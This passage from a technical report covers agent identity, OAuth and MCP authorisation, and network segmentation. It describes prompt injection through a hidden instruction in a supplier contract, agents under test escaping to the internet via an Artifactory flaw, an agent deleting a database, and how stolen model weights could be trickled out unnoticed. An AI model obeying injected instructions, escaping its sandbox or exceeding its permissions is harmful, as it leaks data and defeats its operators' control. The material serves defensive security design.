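SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and renewal starts about halfway through. A thief who copies a certificate and its key has at most an hour to use them, whereas a forgotten API key may work for years. To shut down the refund agent, an administrator deletes its registration so that it receives no further certificates, while the manager and the other programs keep running. The agent's last certificate can still be valid for up to an hour, which is long enough to pay many false refunds, so the database also needs a way to refuse the identifier immediately.

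SPIFFE also allows a signed token instead of a certificate, for connections that pass through equipment that can't forward the certificate check. Anyone who holds this bearer token can use it, so it should last only minutes and name the service it is meant for.

These checks are only as precise as the registration. If the administrator accepts any program that runs under the customer service account, the newsletter program can also obtain the refund agent's identity. Requiring a specific hash of the code is stricter, but someone has to update the hash with every release. Neither the account nor the hash shows what the language model has read. An agent that has been manipulated by a malicious email still runs the same code under the same account, so SPIRE will continue to renew its certificate.

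Agents on laptops are harder to identify. An agent that runs under the manager's account looks like the manager to the operating system, unless the helper also examines the program itself. NIST adds that local agents are difficult to keep in a central register and often store permanent credentials in local files. It expects people to keep using these agents because they are convenient, and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little access to the rest of the computer. The refund agent does not need to run on a laptop, so the retailer should run it on a server.

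### Tokens that work only with a key

Many web services expect an access token instead of checking a client's certificate. The token is often issued through OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access, and is often a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps.

The agent first creates a pair of keys. The service that issues the token writes a hash of the public key into it. With every request the agent then sends the token together with a newly signed proof, which contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving service accepts the request only if

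- hash(public key in the proof) = key hash in the token,
- the signature on the proof is valid for that public key, and
- the address matches, the time is recent and the number is new.

A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof. If the thief also records an old proof, it won't work for another address, and a service that stores the numbers from recent proofs will reject it as a repeat.

Mutual TLS achieves much the same at the connection level. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, as in step 6 above. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. This suits an internal network whose programs already have certificates from SPIRE. DPoP is easier to use across the internet, where a proxy often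 ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the service.

DPoP's proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If a proxy between the agent and the payment service decrypts the traffic, whoever controls that proxy can change a refund from £20 to £2,000 without invalidating the proof.

In 2023, Lasso Security found Hugging Face tokens on public websites. If Hugging Face had tied the tokens to keys, a thief couldn't have used them unless the developers had published the keys too. This would also make it harder for attackers to share access. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, AI agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update. NIST recommends DPoP against token theft, and in September it finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

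These methods give much less protection once an intruder controls the agent's machine. He doesn't need to copy the private key, because he can have the machine sign his requests with it. A security chip can prevent the key from being copied, so he loses access when the retailer removes him from the machine. Until then, the chip can't distinguish his requests from the agent's. With full control of the operating system, he can also deceive the SPIRE helper and collect the identities of other programs. SPIRE limits this damage by giving each machine only the identities registered for it. The retailer should therefore not run the refund agent on the same machine as the program that replaces the live fraud model.

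An agent hijacked by prompt injection still authenticates correctly, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. Help Net Security's interview with Thakker covers a common attempt at a remedy, a proxy that holds the credentials and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. This keeps the credentials away from the agent, and it is the only way to do so for services that accept nothing but permanent API keys. But a hijacked agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy. Thakker calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", meaning a program that others can trick into using its authority for them. He wants the proxy to verify each agent's identity and connect only to listed destinations. He also warns against using one credential for all the agents behind the proxy, because the logs then don't show which agent made each request.

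### What should the identity name?

The example identifier includes an organisation and a job, but not the model version, the manager, or which copy of the agent is running. Each missing detail would help answer a different question after something goes wrong.

| What the identity could name | Question it would answer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model made this decision? | Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model |
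| Running instance | Which copy sent this request? | A copy may exist for seconds, so nobody can write access rules for it in advance |
| Operator | Which organisation is responsible? | The operator's refund agent and newsletter program look alike |
| Person served | On whose behalf did the agent act? | The agent looks like the person, and some agents serve no one in particular |

Booth and colleagues leave this question open in their concept paper. They ask which details an agent's identity must include, whether they should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses.

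SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends giving an agent a lasting identity, tied to its organisation and to the hardware and software it runs on, and separate temporary permissions for each task. The agent's record would also name the chain of people or programs that gave it authority, ending with a human or organisation that can be held legally responsible for it. Separating identity from permissions seems sensible, because an auditor can follow one agent over several years while its permissions change daily. Tying a lasting identity to hardware is harder to justify, because cloud platforms routinely restart a program on a different machine, and SPIFFE lets it keep the same identifier when they do.

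SpruceID builds digital credentials and wallets and recommends both for agents. It says that OAuth and SPIFFE don't fully cover chains of delegation, permissions an agent can carry from one organisation to another, or checks that work offline. These gaps matter for an agent that deals with many organisations, but matter little inside one retailer. SpruceID also proposes that NIST build a demonstration comparing the kind of credential SpruceID builds with OAuth on security, scale and running costs, which would be more informative than either side's claims.

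The password manager company 1Password also responded, arguing in *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including identification, attestation (checking what a program really is), enrolment and authentication. The distinction is useful in SPIRE, for example, because the steps for registering a program, examining it and verifying its certificate can each fail separately.

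The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) takes an approach close to SPIFFE's. Its drafts identify a workload by an address-like name within a trust domain and tie its credential to a private key. They handle information about the user behind a request separately. The name in effect identifies the operator and the job, and it need not include a model version. In August, NIST still described WIMSE as an emerging standard.

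Leaving the version out of the identifier risks what Kantara calls "identity drift", where an agent's abilities change while its level of trust stays the same. If the retailer replaces the refund agent's model with a more capable one, or adds a tool that can close customer accounts, the identifier and its permissions don't change. Including the version would force someone to review the access rules after every update, but people would soon tire of this and approve the changes without reading them. Recording the version in the log next to the identifier is easier. A firm that rents its model can't verify this entry, though, because it can hash its own program but not the weights on the provider's servers.

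It is also better to leave the person served out of the agent's name. Thakker's example is an agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business, which should run under its own identity alone. An agent that changes an engineer's infrastructure should carry both its own identity and hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent may alternate between working independently and working for a user. A fixed name that included the user would be wrong whenever the agent worked independently. If each request instead carries the agent's identity and that of any person it is acting for, the retailer's log can show that the manager's agent paid a refund on her authority, not that she paid it herself.

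NIST gives similar advice in the ten design tenets for agent identity systems it published on 27 October 2026. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it.

### Agents on the open web

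Inside the retailer, one administrator decides which identities exist. Two companies can connect their SPIFFE trust domains by exchanging the public keys of their signing authorities, but each then relies on the other's administrators, servers and key management. In a comment on NIST's August post, the company Hushmesh objects that these dependencies accumulate as agents from several organisations work together. The retailer may accept such dependence on its payment provider, but it can't make the same agreement with every shopping agent that visits its website.

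Those agents are also the hardest to recognise. According to South and colleagues, an agent that operates a browser bypasses the controls built into APIs, because it clicks through the same pages as a person. If it has its user's password, the retailer may not be able to tell the agent from the user. John Fiske, who leads Kantara's work on identity risk, considers agents posing as humans one of the biggest risks.

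Websites have long identified honest bots by a name that the bot sends with each request, or by its IP address. Anyone can send a false name, and IP addresses work badly for agents that share a cloud provider's addresses or run on their users' own computers. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at the network company Cloudflare proposed in 2025 and for which the IETF has set up a working group, uses signatures instead:

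1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. The agent signs parts of each web request, including the name of the site it is visiting, together with the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. It adds the signature to the request and states where to find the public key.
4. The visited site fetches the key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

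If the signature is valid, the retailer knows that whoever holds the key published by, say, agents.example made the request. This identifies the operator but not the person the agent is shopping for. It also doesn't show that the agent will behave well, since a criminal can register a web address and publish a key like anyone else. A missing signature doesn't prove that a person made the request, because a dishonest agent can leave it out. The scheme is therefore useful mainly to honest operators who want recognition and to sites that want to treat known agents differently from unknown ones.

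The retailer can't tell from the operator's signature whether a particular customer sent the agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue credentials to agents and bind them to their users' identities. That would let a customer's agent log in as her agent, without her password. NIST said in August 2026 that this work was in its early phases, and warned that people will continue to share passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

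Some people object to identifying web agents at all. Once signatures are common, sites may block everything unsigned, and the few companies that filter traffic for much of the web could decide which operators are acceptable. A student who writes a small agent to compare prices would have trouble getting onto these companies' approved lists. South and colleagues argue instead that reliable authentication of web agents is needed to protect the open web from lockdown. This is plausible because a site that can't tell a useful agent from an abusive one may well block both. The likelier outcome depends less on the signature than on who keeps the lists and whether a rejected operator can appeal.

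The other objection concerns tracking, and the risk depends on how keys are assigned. If an operator signs for all its users with one key, the signature reveals only that one of perhaps millions of people sent the agent. But if each user's agent has its own permanent key, sites could compare keys and track that person, even if she has blocked cookies. A credential bound to the user should therefore use a different key for each site, as passkeys do.

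Work on agents from unknown organisations lags behind work on agents inside a company. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of their project's first stage because a company has more control over its own agents. The October tenets cover consumer uses, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists it as still soliciting comments.

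## How does an agent prove what it may do, and for whom?

The retailer's file server can use a workload identity to identify the program calling it, but it must also determine what that program may do and whose authority it is using. Suppose the manager asks an assistant on her laptop to fetch the contract with the retailer's kettle supplier. She can read and change every file on the server, including staff records, but the assistant only needs to read that contract.

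OAuth lets her lend the assistant that part of her access without giving it her password. The standard has four roles:

- The resource owner is the person who lends the access, here the manager.
- The client is the program that borrows it, here the assistant.
- The resource server, here the file server, holds the documents and checks the token that comes with each request.
- The authorisation server logs the manager in, asks for her consent and issues the token. It may belong to a different organisation from the file server.

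*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the resource server to a bouncer. Just as a bouncer can turn away someone with a valid passport, the file server can refuse a request that its own rules forbid, even if the token is genuine.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to agents. Its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), although many of these were probably automated. The rules of 28 July 2026, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, make authorisation optional, so a server that lets anybody in still complies. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges messages directly with the agent should take its credentials from the computer's settings instead of using these OAuth rules.

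### Fetching one document

The retailer's file server does use authorisation. The assistant has never contacted it before and has no token for it.

1. The assistant asks for the contract. The file server refuses and returns the address of a short document about itself.
2. That document names the authorisation server that the file server trusts. The assistant looks up this authorisation server's web addresses and features.
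3. The assistant identifies itself, usually with a web address where its developer has published its name and the places where it can receive replies.
4. The assistant opens the manager's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names the file server and the permission it wants, called a scope, and includes the hash of a new secret.
5. The manager logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code and, ideally, its own name.
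6. The assistant checks the name and exchanges the code and the secret for an access token.
7. The assistant repeats its request with the token. The file server checks the token and returns the contract.

The assistant looks up the authorisation server to find out where to get a token, but this requires following addresses supplied by a server it doesn't yet trust. A malicious server could send it to a machine inside the retailer's network. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises agents to require encrypted connections, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to any redirects.

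The developer's web address identifies whoever controls it, but not which program on the manager's laptop will receive the reply, so a malicious program there could pose as a well-known assistant. The authorisation server must show the manager where the reply will go, and should warn her if the only listed destination is her own computer.

The secret belongs to a safeguard called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The assistant creates a long random value, the verifier, and first sends only its hash:

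challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The assistant reveals the verifier when it exchanges the code for a token, and the authorisation server checks the verifier against the hash it received earlier. A thief who has only the code can't exchange it, because the verifier can't be worked out from the hash. Without PKCE, the server might accept the code from anyone who intercepted it in the browser. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the assistant must stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

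### A token for one server only

The manager may also connect her assistant to an outside travel agency whose server trusts the same authorisation server. If the file server accepted any token from that authorisation server, a dishonest travel agency could use the token it received from the assistant to read the retailer's files.

Two safeguards work together to prevent a token issued for one server from being used at another. The assistant's request includes a resource parameter, which names the server it wants to use. The authorisation server writes that name into the token as its audience, meaning the server that may accept it. The file server then checks the audience and rejects any token issued for another server. If it skips this check, the resource parameter doesn't prevent misuse. The assistant must send the parameter even to an authorisation server that doesn't support it, but a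 token from such a server may lack an audience.

A thief could still use a stolen token at the file server itself, unless DPoP ties it to a private key.

The issuer check prevents a mix-up between authorisation servers. An assistant deals with many of them, and a malicious one may try to trick the assistant into sending it a code from an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant would send the attacker the verifier along with the code. The assistant therefore records which server it expects a reply from before it opens the browser, then compares that with the name in the reply.

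Since July, assistants have had to make this comparison whenever the reply contains the authorisation server's name. Servers should include their name but don't have to, and the comparison gives no protection if an honest server leaves it out. A later version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require the name.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the issuer check as one of six authorisation changes in the July version. Another change forbids an assistant to reuse credentials from one authorisation server at a different one. Tabata points out that none of the six is new to OAuth. They matter more for agents because a single agent may deal with many servers run by unrelated operators.

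### Asking for more

Suppose the manager then asks the assistant to add a note to the contract. The assistant's token only allows reading, so the file server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The assistant goes back to the authorisation server, the manager approves the wider scope, and the assistant tries again. The MCP term for this is step-up authorisation. It avoids the common mistake of requesting every permission upfront, which would make a stolen token far more useful to a thief.

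Two details of the protocol make it harder to keep scopes narrow. If the file server doesn't say which scope a request needs, the assistant asks for every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers to list only basic permissions, and calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake. The assistant should also request its earlier scopes again whenever it needs a new one, to avoid losing them, so its authority can keep growing during a long job.

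### The confused deputy

An MCP server that passes requests to an outside service can become a confused deputy, using its own authority for the wrong person. For example, the retailer's file server might store old contracts on a cloud storage company's service. The company would recognize the file server by one fixed identity, whichever agent was using it.

Once the manager has approved the file server, the storage company may remember her choice and skip the consent page next time. A stranger's program could then connect through the file server and use the approval she gave for her own assistant. Consent fails as a control here because the storage company records it for the file server as a whole.

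MCP requires such a server to ask for consent separately for each client before it contacts the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and where the resulting token will go.

The file server also must not forward the assistant's token to the storage company. It has to obtain its own token that is valid there. If it forwarded the assistant's token, the storage company might assume that the file server had already checked it, and might record the wrong program in its log. Someone with a stolen token could then use the file server to extract data.

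### Passing work to a second agent

The manager now wants to know which broken kettles the supplier has to pay for. Her assistant passes this job to a contract agent, which runs on one of the retailer's servers and needs to read the contract. If the assistant handed over its own token, the contract agent would have all of the assistant's access, and the log wouldn't show which of the two had acted.

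Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, avoids this. The contract agent presents the assistant's token and proof of its own identity to the authorisation server, which returns a new token with less authority. The permissions might shrink like this:

| Party | What it may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read and change all files | While employed |
| Assistant | Read the folder of supplier contracts | One hour |
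| Contract agent | Read the kettle contract | Five minutes |

Each set of permissions should lie within the one above it:

contract agent ⊆ assistant ⊆ manager

In token exchange, the authorisation server's rules determine how much authority the new token carries, so the retailer has to configure them to refuse any request for more authority than the old token had. The file server should also check the manager's current rights, because she may have lost access to the folder since she gave her consent.

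A scope is usually a short label such as "refunds:write", which can't specify an amount or an order number. Rich authorisation requests, another OAuth extension, let an agent ask for a more specific permission, such as refunding order 4417 up to £50. The consent page can then show the manager those details, and the payment service can enforce them.

IETF engineers have been drafting transaction tokens for requests that pass through several services inside one organisation. The retailer would create one when the refund request enters its systems. The token would record the user, the program that made the request and the details of this one refund, and would expire within minutes. Each internal service would check it and pass it on unchanged. A hijacked stock service couldn't alter the token to refund a different order, because that would invalidate the signature.

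The log should name both the user and the agent. A token issued through token exchange can list the manager as the person served, the contract agent as the program now acting for her, and the assistant as the program that acted before it. Earlier agents are listed only as a record, so the file server bases its decision on the manager and the current agent.

Protection can weaken at each step of such a chain. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 119 MCP servers that use OAuth. Of these, 81 connected to a further service on the user's behalf, and some of the 81 required PKCE from the agent but didn't use it in their own requests to the next service.

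### Enterprise-managed authorisation

A firm whose 500 employees each use 12 MCP servers would need 6,000 separate approvals before any agent asked for a wider scope. In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol project declared a remedy stable, after users had named repeated consent prompts as one of their biggest problems. With enterprise-managed authorisation, the employer decides which servers its staff may use. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the process:

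1. The manager logs in to her assistant through the retailer's identity provider, the service that handles all staff logins. The assistant receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the file server.
3. The identity provider checks the retailer's policy, for example whether her department may use that server. If so, it issues a signed grant.
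4. The assistant exchanges the grant for an access token at the file server's authorisation server. The manager sees no consent page.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), explains that the grant is an application of token exchange. Parecki works for Okta, the first identity provider to support the system. Anthropic added it to Claude, and Microsoft added it to its code editor, Visual Studio Code. The first servers to support it included those of Asana, Atlassian and Figma. WorkOS, another identity company, lists Datadog, Notion and Slack as later additions. The feature is optional and never active by default.

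The retailer gets one place to set policy and one record of who may use what. Employees are also less likely to connect a private account to a work tool by mistake. When someone leaves, an administrator can withdraw her access to every server at once. The Model Context Protocol describes this as immediate, but a token her assistant already holds may well keep working until it expires, unless the file server checks again or cancels it.

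Central control also makes a careless policy more harmful. If an administrator allows a whole department to change files, every assistant in that department can do so, including the assistants of people who only read files. Employees also no longer see the consent page, where one of them might have noticed something odd. Central control still seems worthwhile for a firm with competent administrators, since few people read consent pages carefully when they see many of them. It doesn't help private users, who have no employer to decide for them.

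### What a valid token does not prevent

Suppose the kettle supplier has hidden an instruction in its contract telling any AI assistant that reads it to send back the retailer's contracts with other suppliers. The assistant's token is genuine, was meant for this server and covers the whole folder, so the assistant can leak the competitors' prices even though every safeguard in the protocol works as designed. Prompt injection still succeeded against the best models of July 2026, though less often than against earlier ones.

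A broad scope can also cause harm without an attacker. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had permission to run deletion commands, so asking for proof of that permission would not have prevented the deletion.

Consent is a weak safeguard here because the manager gives it before she knows what the agent will do. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records her consent once, while the agent may rely on it hundreds of calls later, in ways she didn't foresee. Step-up authorisation gives her another chance to decide, but it still depends on her reading the request. People who see many such requests learn to click "allow", as happens with push approvals for logins. Others decline requests that list too many permissions, according to the Model Context Protocol. The complaints that led to enterprise-managed authorisation show that people find the prompts tiresome, but not how often they approve something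 harmful.

Narrower scopes limit the damage most directly. If the assistant's token covered only the kettle contract, the file server would not release the others, regardless of the hidden instruction. But narrow scopes lead to more consent requests, which makes people less likely to read them. One compromise, suggested in the Model Context Protocol, is for a server to request related scopes together, so that the user approves them as a group instead of one by one.

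A plan that the manager approves in advance can reduce both problems. CaMeL fixes an agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted text. The assistant could likewise show the manager a short plan to read the kettle contract, list the kettles customers returned this year and draft a claim. She would approve it once, and a rich authorisation request could carry the plan's limits to the authorisation server. Her approval would then not cover reading the other contracts. Like CaMeL, this suits only jobs with predictable steps.

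The retailer can also check each action against a policy when the agent attempts it. Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, argues in *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* that OAuth scopes can't determine whether a particular action should go ahead. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but under the Model Context Protocol, too, a server shouldn't treat the scopes in a token as sufficient on their own.

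Such a policy can use information that a token issued an hour ago can't contain. For example, it could let the assistant read three contracts but stop it from reading a twentieth within a minute. It could also block a refund to a card that isn't on file, or require a person to approve any deletion. Someone has to maintain these rules, and the rules can't catch a harmful action that looks normal, such as emailing the kettle contract to someone the manager often writes to.

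For the retailer, the best combination is probably a narrow token, an automatic policy check on every action and a consent request only for the few actions that are hard to undo. The manager might then read the requests, because there would be few of them.

### How many servers check at all?

These safeguards protect only servers that use them. Zhou and colleagues published the largest scan of live servers in May 2026. They found 28,715 candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected systems and contacted each one. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, reports on servers he tested in July 2026.

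Two other surveys used different sources. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 addresses from two public directories. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, written for the security company Astrix, Skverer (2025) examined the published code of open-source servers.

| Survey | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Published May 2026 | 40.55% no authentication, 29.00% static token or key, 30.45% OAuth |
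| Padilla | 414 live servers | July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 servers that could be reached | June 2025, according to the paper | 63 required authentication, 7 were open, 6 connections failed |
| Skverer | Over 5,200 open-source servers | Published October 2025 | 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived static secrets, 8.5% use OAuth |

The 91.8% figure includes servers that accept a static key, so it isn't the share of servers open to anyone. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Padilla's sample is much smaller and he looked in different places, which may explain the gap. Of the 464 servers he confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so any such percentage goes out of date quickly.

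Skverer's figure for OAuth is low partly because developers write many open-source servers to run on a user's own computer, where the protocol's OAuth rules are not meant to apply. Even there, a permanent key in a settings file is easy to steal.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its operator had mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

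Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each used it, for a total of 325. Of these servers, 96.6% had weaknesses in dynamic client registration, an older way for unknown agents to register that the July rules keep only for compatibility. However, the researchers could test only servers that let unknown agents register this way and let outsiders complete the login. They had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be safer.

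Whether a server requires authentication seems to depend partly on where it is hosted. In Sohail's survey, 53 of the 56 servers hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform, required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts a login in front of the servers it hosts, so their developers don't have to build one. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose such a platform.

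A login also keeps out people who want to inspect a server before trusting it. A malicious operator can hide instructions in a server's tool descriptions, which an agent reads as soon as it connects. Sohail could scan these descriptions on only the seven open servers, and the scanner found nothing harmful. To check a server behind a login, the retailer first has to obtain credentials, and it should run the scan before it lets an agent with access to real files connect.

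## How should the network around AI workloads be divided?

The company that left its customer database on an MCP server without a login would have had a much smaller problem if its network had blocked outside connections to the server. Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other regardless of the tokens they hold, so it still helps when an attacker has a valid token or has hijacked an agent.

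### Six zones

The retailer could group its machines by the harm an intruder could do from each:

- Data preparation holds the archive of customer email and cleans files from outside suppliers.
- Training holds the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.
- Weight storage holds the candidate and release repositories.
- Serving runs the released models and answers queries, so it needs a usable copy of the weights in memory.
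- Agent sandboxes run the refund agent and any code it writes. Anything here may be following a stranger's instructions.
- Administration is where engineers change settings, including the firewall rules.

A firewall between the zones refuses every connection that isn't on a list, a policy called default deny. A list of forbidden connections would be as incomplete as a scanner's denylist. The retailer's first list might look like this:

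| Connection starts in | May reach | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Listed data suppliers | Download training data |
| Training | Data preparation | Read approved datasets |
| Training | Weight storage | Read the starting model, save candidates |
| Serving | Weight storage | Read released models |
| Retailer's website | Serving | Send claims, receive verdicts |
| Agent sandboxes | Serving | Query the language model |
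| Agent sandboxes | Mail server, order database, payment provider | Read claims, look up orders, pay refunds |
| Training, agent sandboxes | Package mirror | Install software |
| Package mirror | Listed public package sites | Fetch software |
| Administration | Every zone | Repairs and releases, through one logged gateway |
| Anywhere else | Nothing | Refused by default |

The first column matters because a firewall can let a machine reply over a connection without letting it open one. A serving machine can request a model from weight storage, but an intruder in weight storage can't open a connection to the serving machines. Data still flows both ways, and the reply to a serving machine contains the weights.

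No row leads into administration, so a hijacked agent can't reach the machines that control the firewall. No row connects one agent sandbox to another either. The retailer should apply default deny inside the sandbox zone too, or one hijacked agent could attack the others.

### Paths through a permitted service

The training zone in this table has no direct internet access, but its programs need software packages from public websites. A package mirror is an internal server that downloads these packages when a machine in the zone requests them, and keeps copies. If a flaw lets that machine choose what the mirror contacts, the machine can reach the internet through the mirror.

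OpenAI used internal mirrors, including a product called Artifactory, so that its test environments would not contact public package sites directly. In July 2026, agents under test exploited a flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet through it. The network rules allowed the agents to connect to Artifactory, so a firewall that checked only those connections would not have blocked them.

An administrator can look for such routes by joining up the rows of the table. If zone A may contact B, and B may contact C, an intruder who takes over B can get from A to C. The retailer's table contains at least three of these routes:

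- training → package mirror → public package sites
- training → data preparation → outside suppliers
- agent sandboxes → serving → weight storage

The retailer can close the second route with a data store that never initiates connections. The data preparation zone writes approved datasets to it, and the training zone can only read them. The third route is harder to close because serving machines need the model weights. But if the refund agent's language model and the fraud model run on separate machines, each with access only to its own model's weights, an agent that breaks into the language model's server can't fetch the fraud model.

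Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the vendor LangGuard AI, made a similar proposal for the package mirror, quoted in The Stack. He called the agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". Instead, an agent would ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package in a read-only location. This removes the automatic fetch, but the person or agent handling the request must still refuse dangerous ones.

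Keirstead also said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. If the diode let packages in, test results couldn't leave through it, so researchers would need a second, guarded route to get them out.

### OpenAI's redesigned isolation

In August 2026 OpenAI described how it was rebuilding the isolation of its research systems. Some of the work was still in progress.

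The first change restricts outgoing traffic to approved destinations. OpenAI also limits indirect routes, including shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. Technical controls block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached internet service that specific jobs need. Other research workloads can use that service to fetch live pages with case-by-case approval.

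OpenAI also requires untrusted code written by models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The reason lies in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, compared the options in a talk that The Stack reported:

- A program running directly on a machine uses that machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may give it control of everything.
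- A container hides other programs and files from it but still shares the kernel.
- gVisor, a tool developed at Google, intercepts many requests before they reach the kernel. An attacker would usually need to defeat gVisor first.
- A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host.

An agent that takes over the kernel in a microVM controls only that virtual machine. To escape, it has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or emulates its disks and network card. Bhardwaj said that microVMs make escape much harder but not impossible. They also don't stop an agent from getting out through a connection that the administrator has deliberately allowed, such as one to a package mirror.

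The third change puts two independent layers of network isolation around these workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both layers contain one is 1 in 10,000. If both layers take their rules from the same settings file, a mistake in that file affects both, so the chance stays at about 1 in 100. Two layers also don't help if both allow the same vulnerable service, so OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

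OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new ways out. In a cloud, a program with the right credentials can often change firewall rules, so a training job with an administrator's credentials could give itself internet access. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce OpenAI's boundaries from outside the workload. The retailer could likewise let only accounts in the administration zone change network rules.

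OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly. Its report contains no results from such tests, so outsiders can't judge how well the new design works.

### Slowing the theft of weights

Model weights are unusual secrets because they are so large. The time to send them is

time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits sent per second

Parameters are, roughly, the individual numbers in the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. The table also includes a copy that a thief has quantised to 4 bits per parameter, which takes up 250 gigabytes.

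| Speed at which data can leave | 16-bit weights | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

A limit on outgoing bandwidth gives the defender time to notice a large theft, though it doesn't stop one by itself. It does little to protect small files. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could copy out a 10-megabyte customer list in eight seconds.

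Anthropic announced such limits in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, as one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It called the limits preliminary and gave no figure, so it is unclear which row of the table applies. The limits are meant to make a theft show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Over time, Anthropic expects to lower them until it is very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker who has compromised much of its network. Working on the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

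Compression weakens the argument considerably. A thief can transfer the 4-bit copy out four times as fast, and may well accept the loss of quality, since many ordinary users do. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found that 72% of the model formats observed in a scan of public AI servers were 4-bit. Defenders should therefore base their calculations on the smallest useful copy of a model.

A thief can also leak the weights slowly, mixed with permitted traffic or split across several connections. Ten connections at 1 megabit per second carry as much as one at 10, so the defender has to track the total data leaving the network, over months as well as minutes.

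This works better when less legitimate data leaves the network. Suppose the retailer's model sends 100,000 answers of 2,000 bytes a day, or 200 megabytes. A thief who replaced every answer with a piece of the 4-bit copy would need 1,250 days to send it all. A large provider that sent a billion such answers a day would send out 2 terabytes of text. A thief who hid the same copy in that traffic over 100 days would increase it by only 0.125%, too little to notice from the total.

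The provider can address this by limiting each server separately. If it spreads the billion answers over 10,000 servers, each one needs to send only 200 megabytes a day. A thief who controls a single server then needs 1,250 days again, but one who controls 1,000 servers needs little more than a day.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Zones give little protection against whoever runs the machines. If the retailer rents GPUs, an administrator at the cloud company may be able to read the weights from memory without crossing any of the retailer's firewalls. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The server's main processor runs a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never receives. NVIDIA's GPUs extend this protection to the model's calculations.

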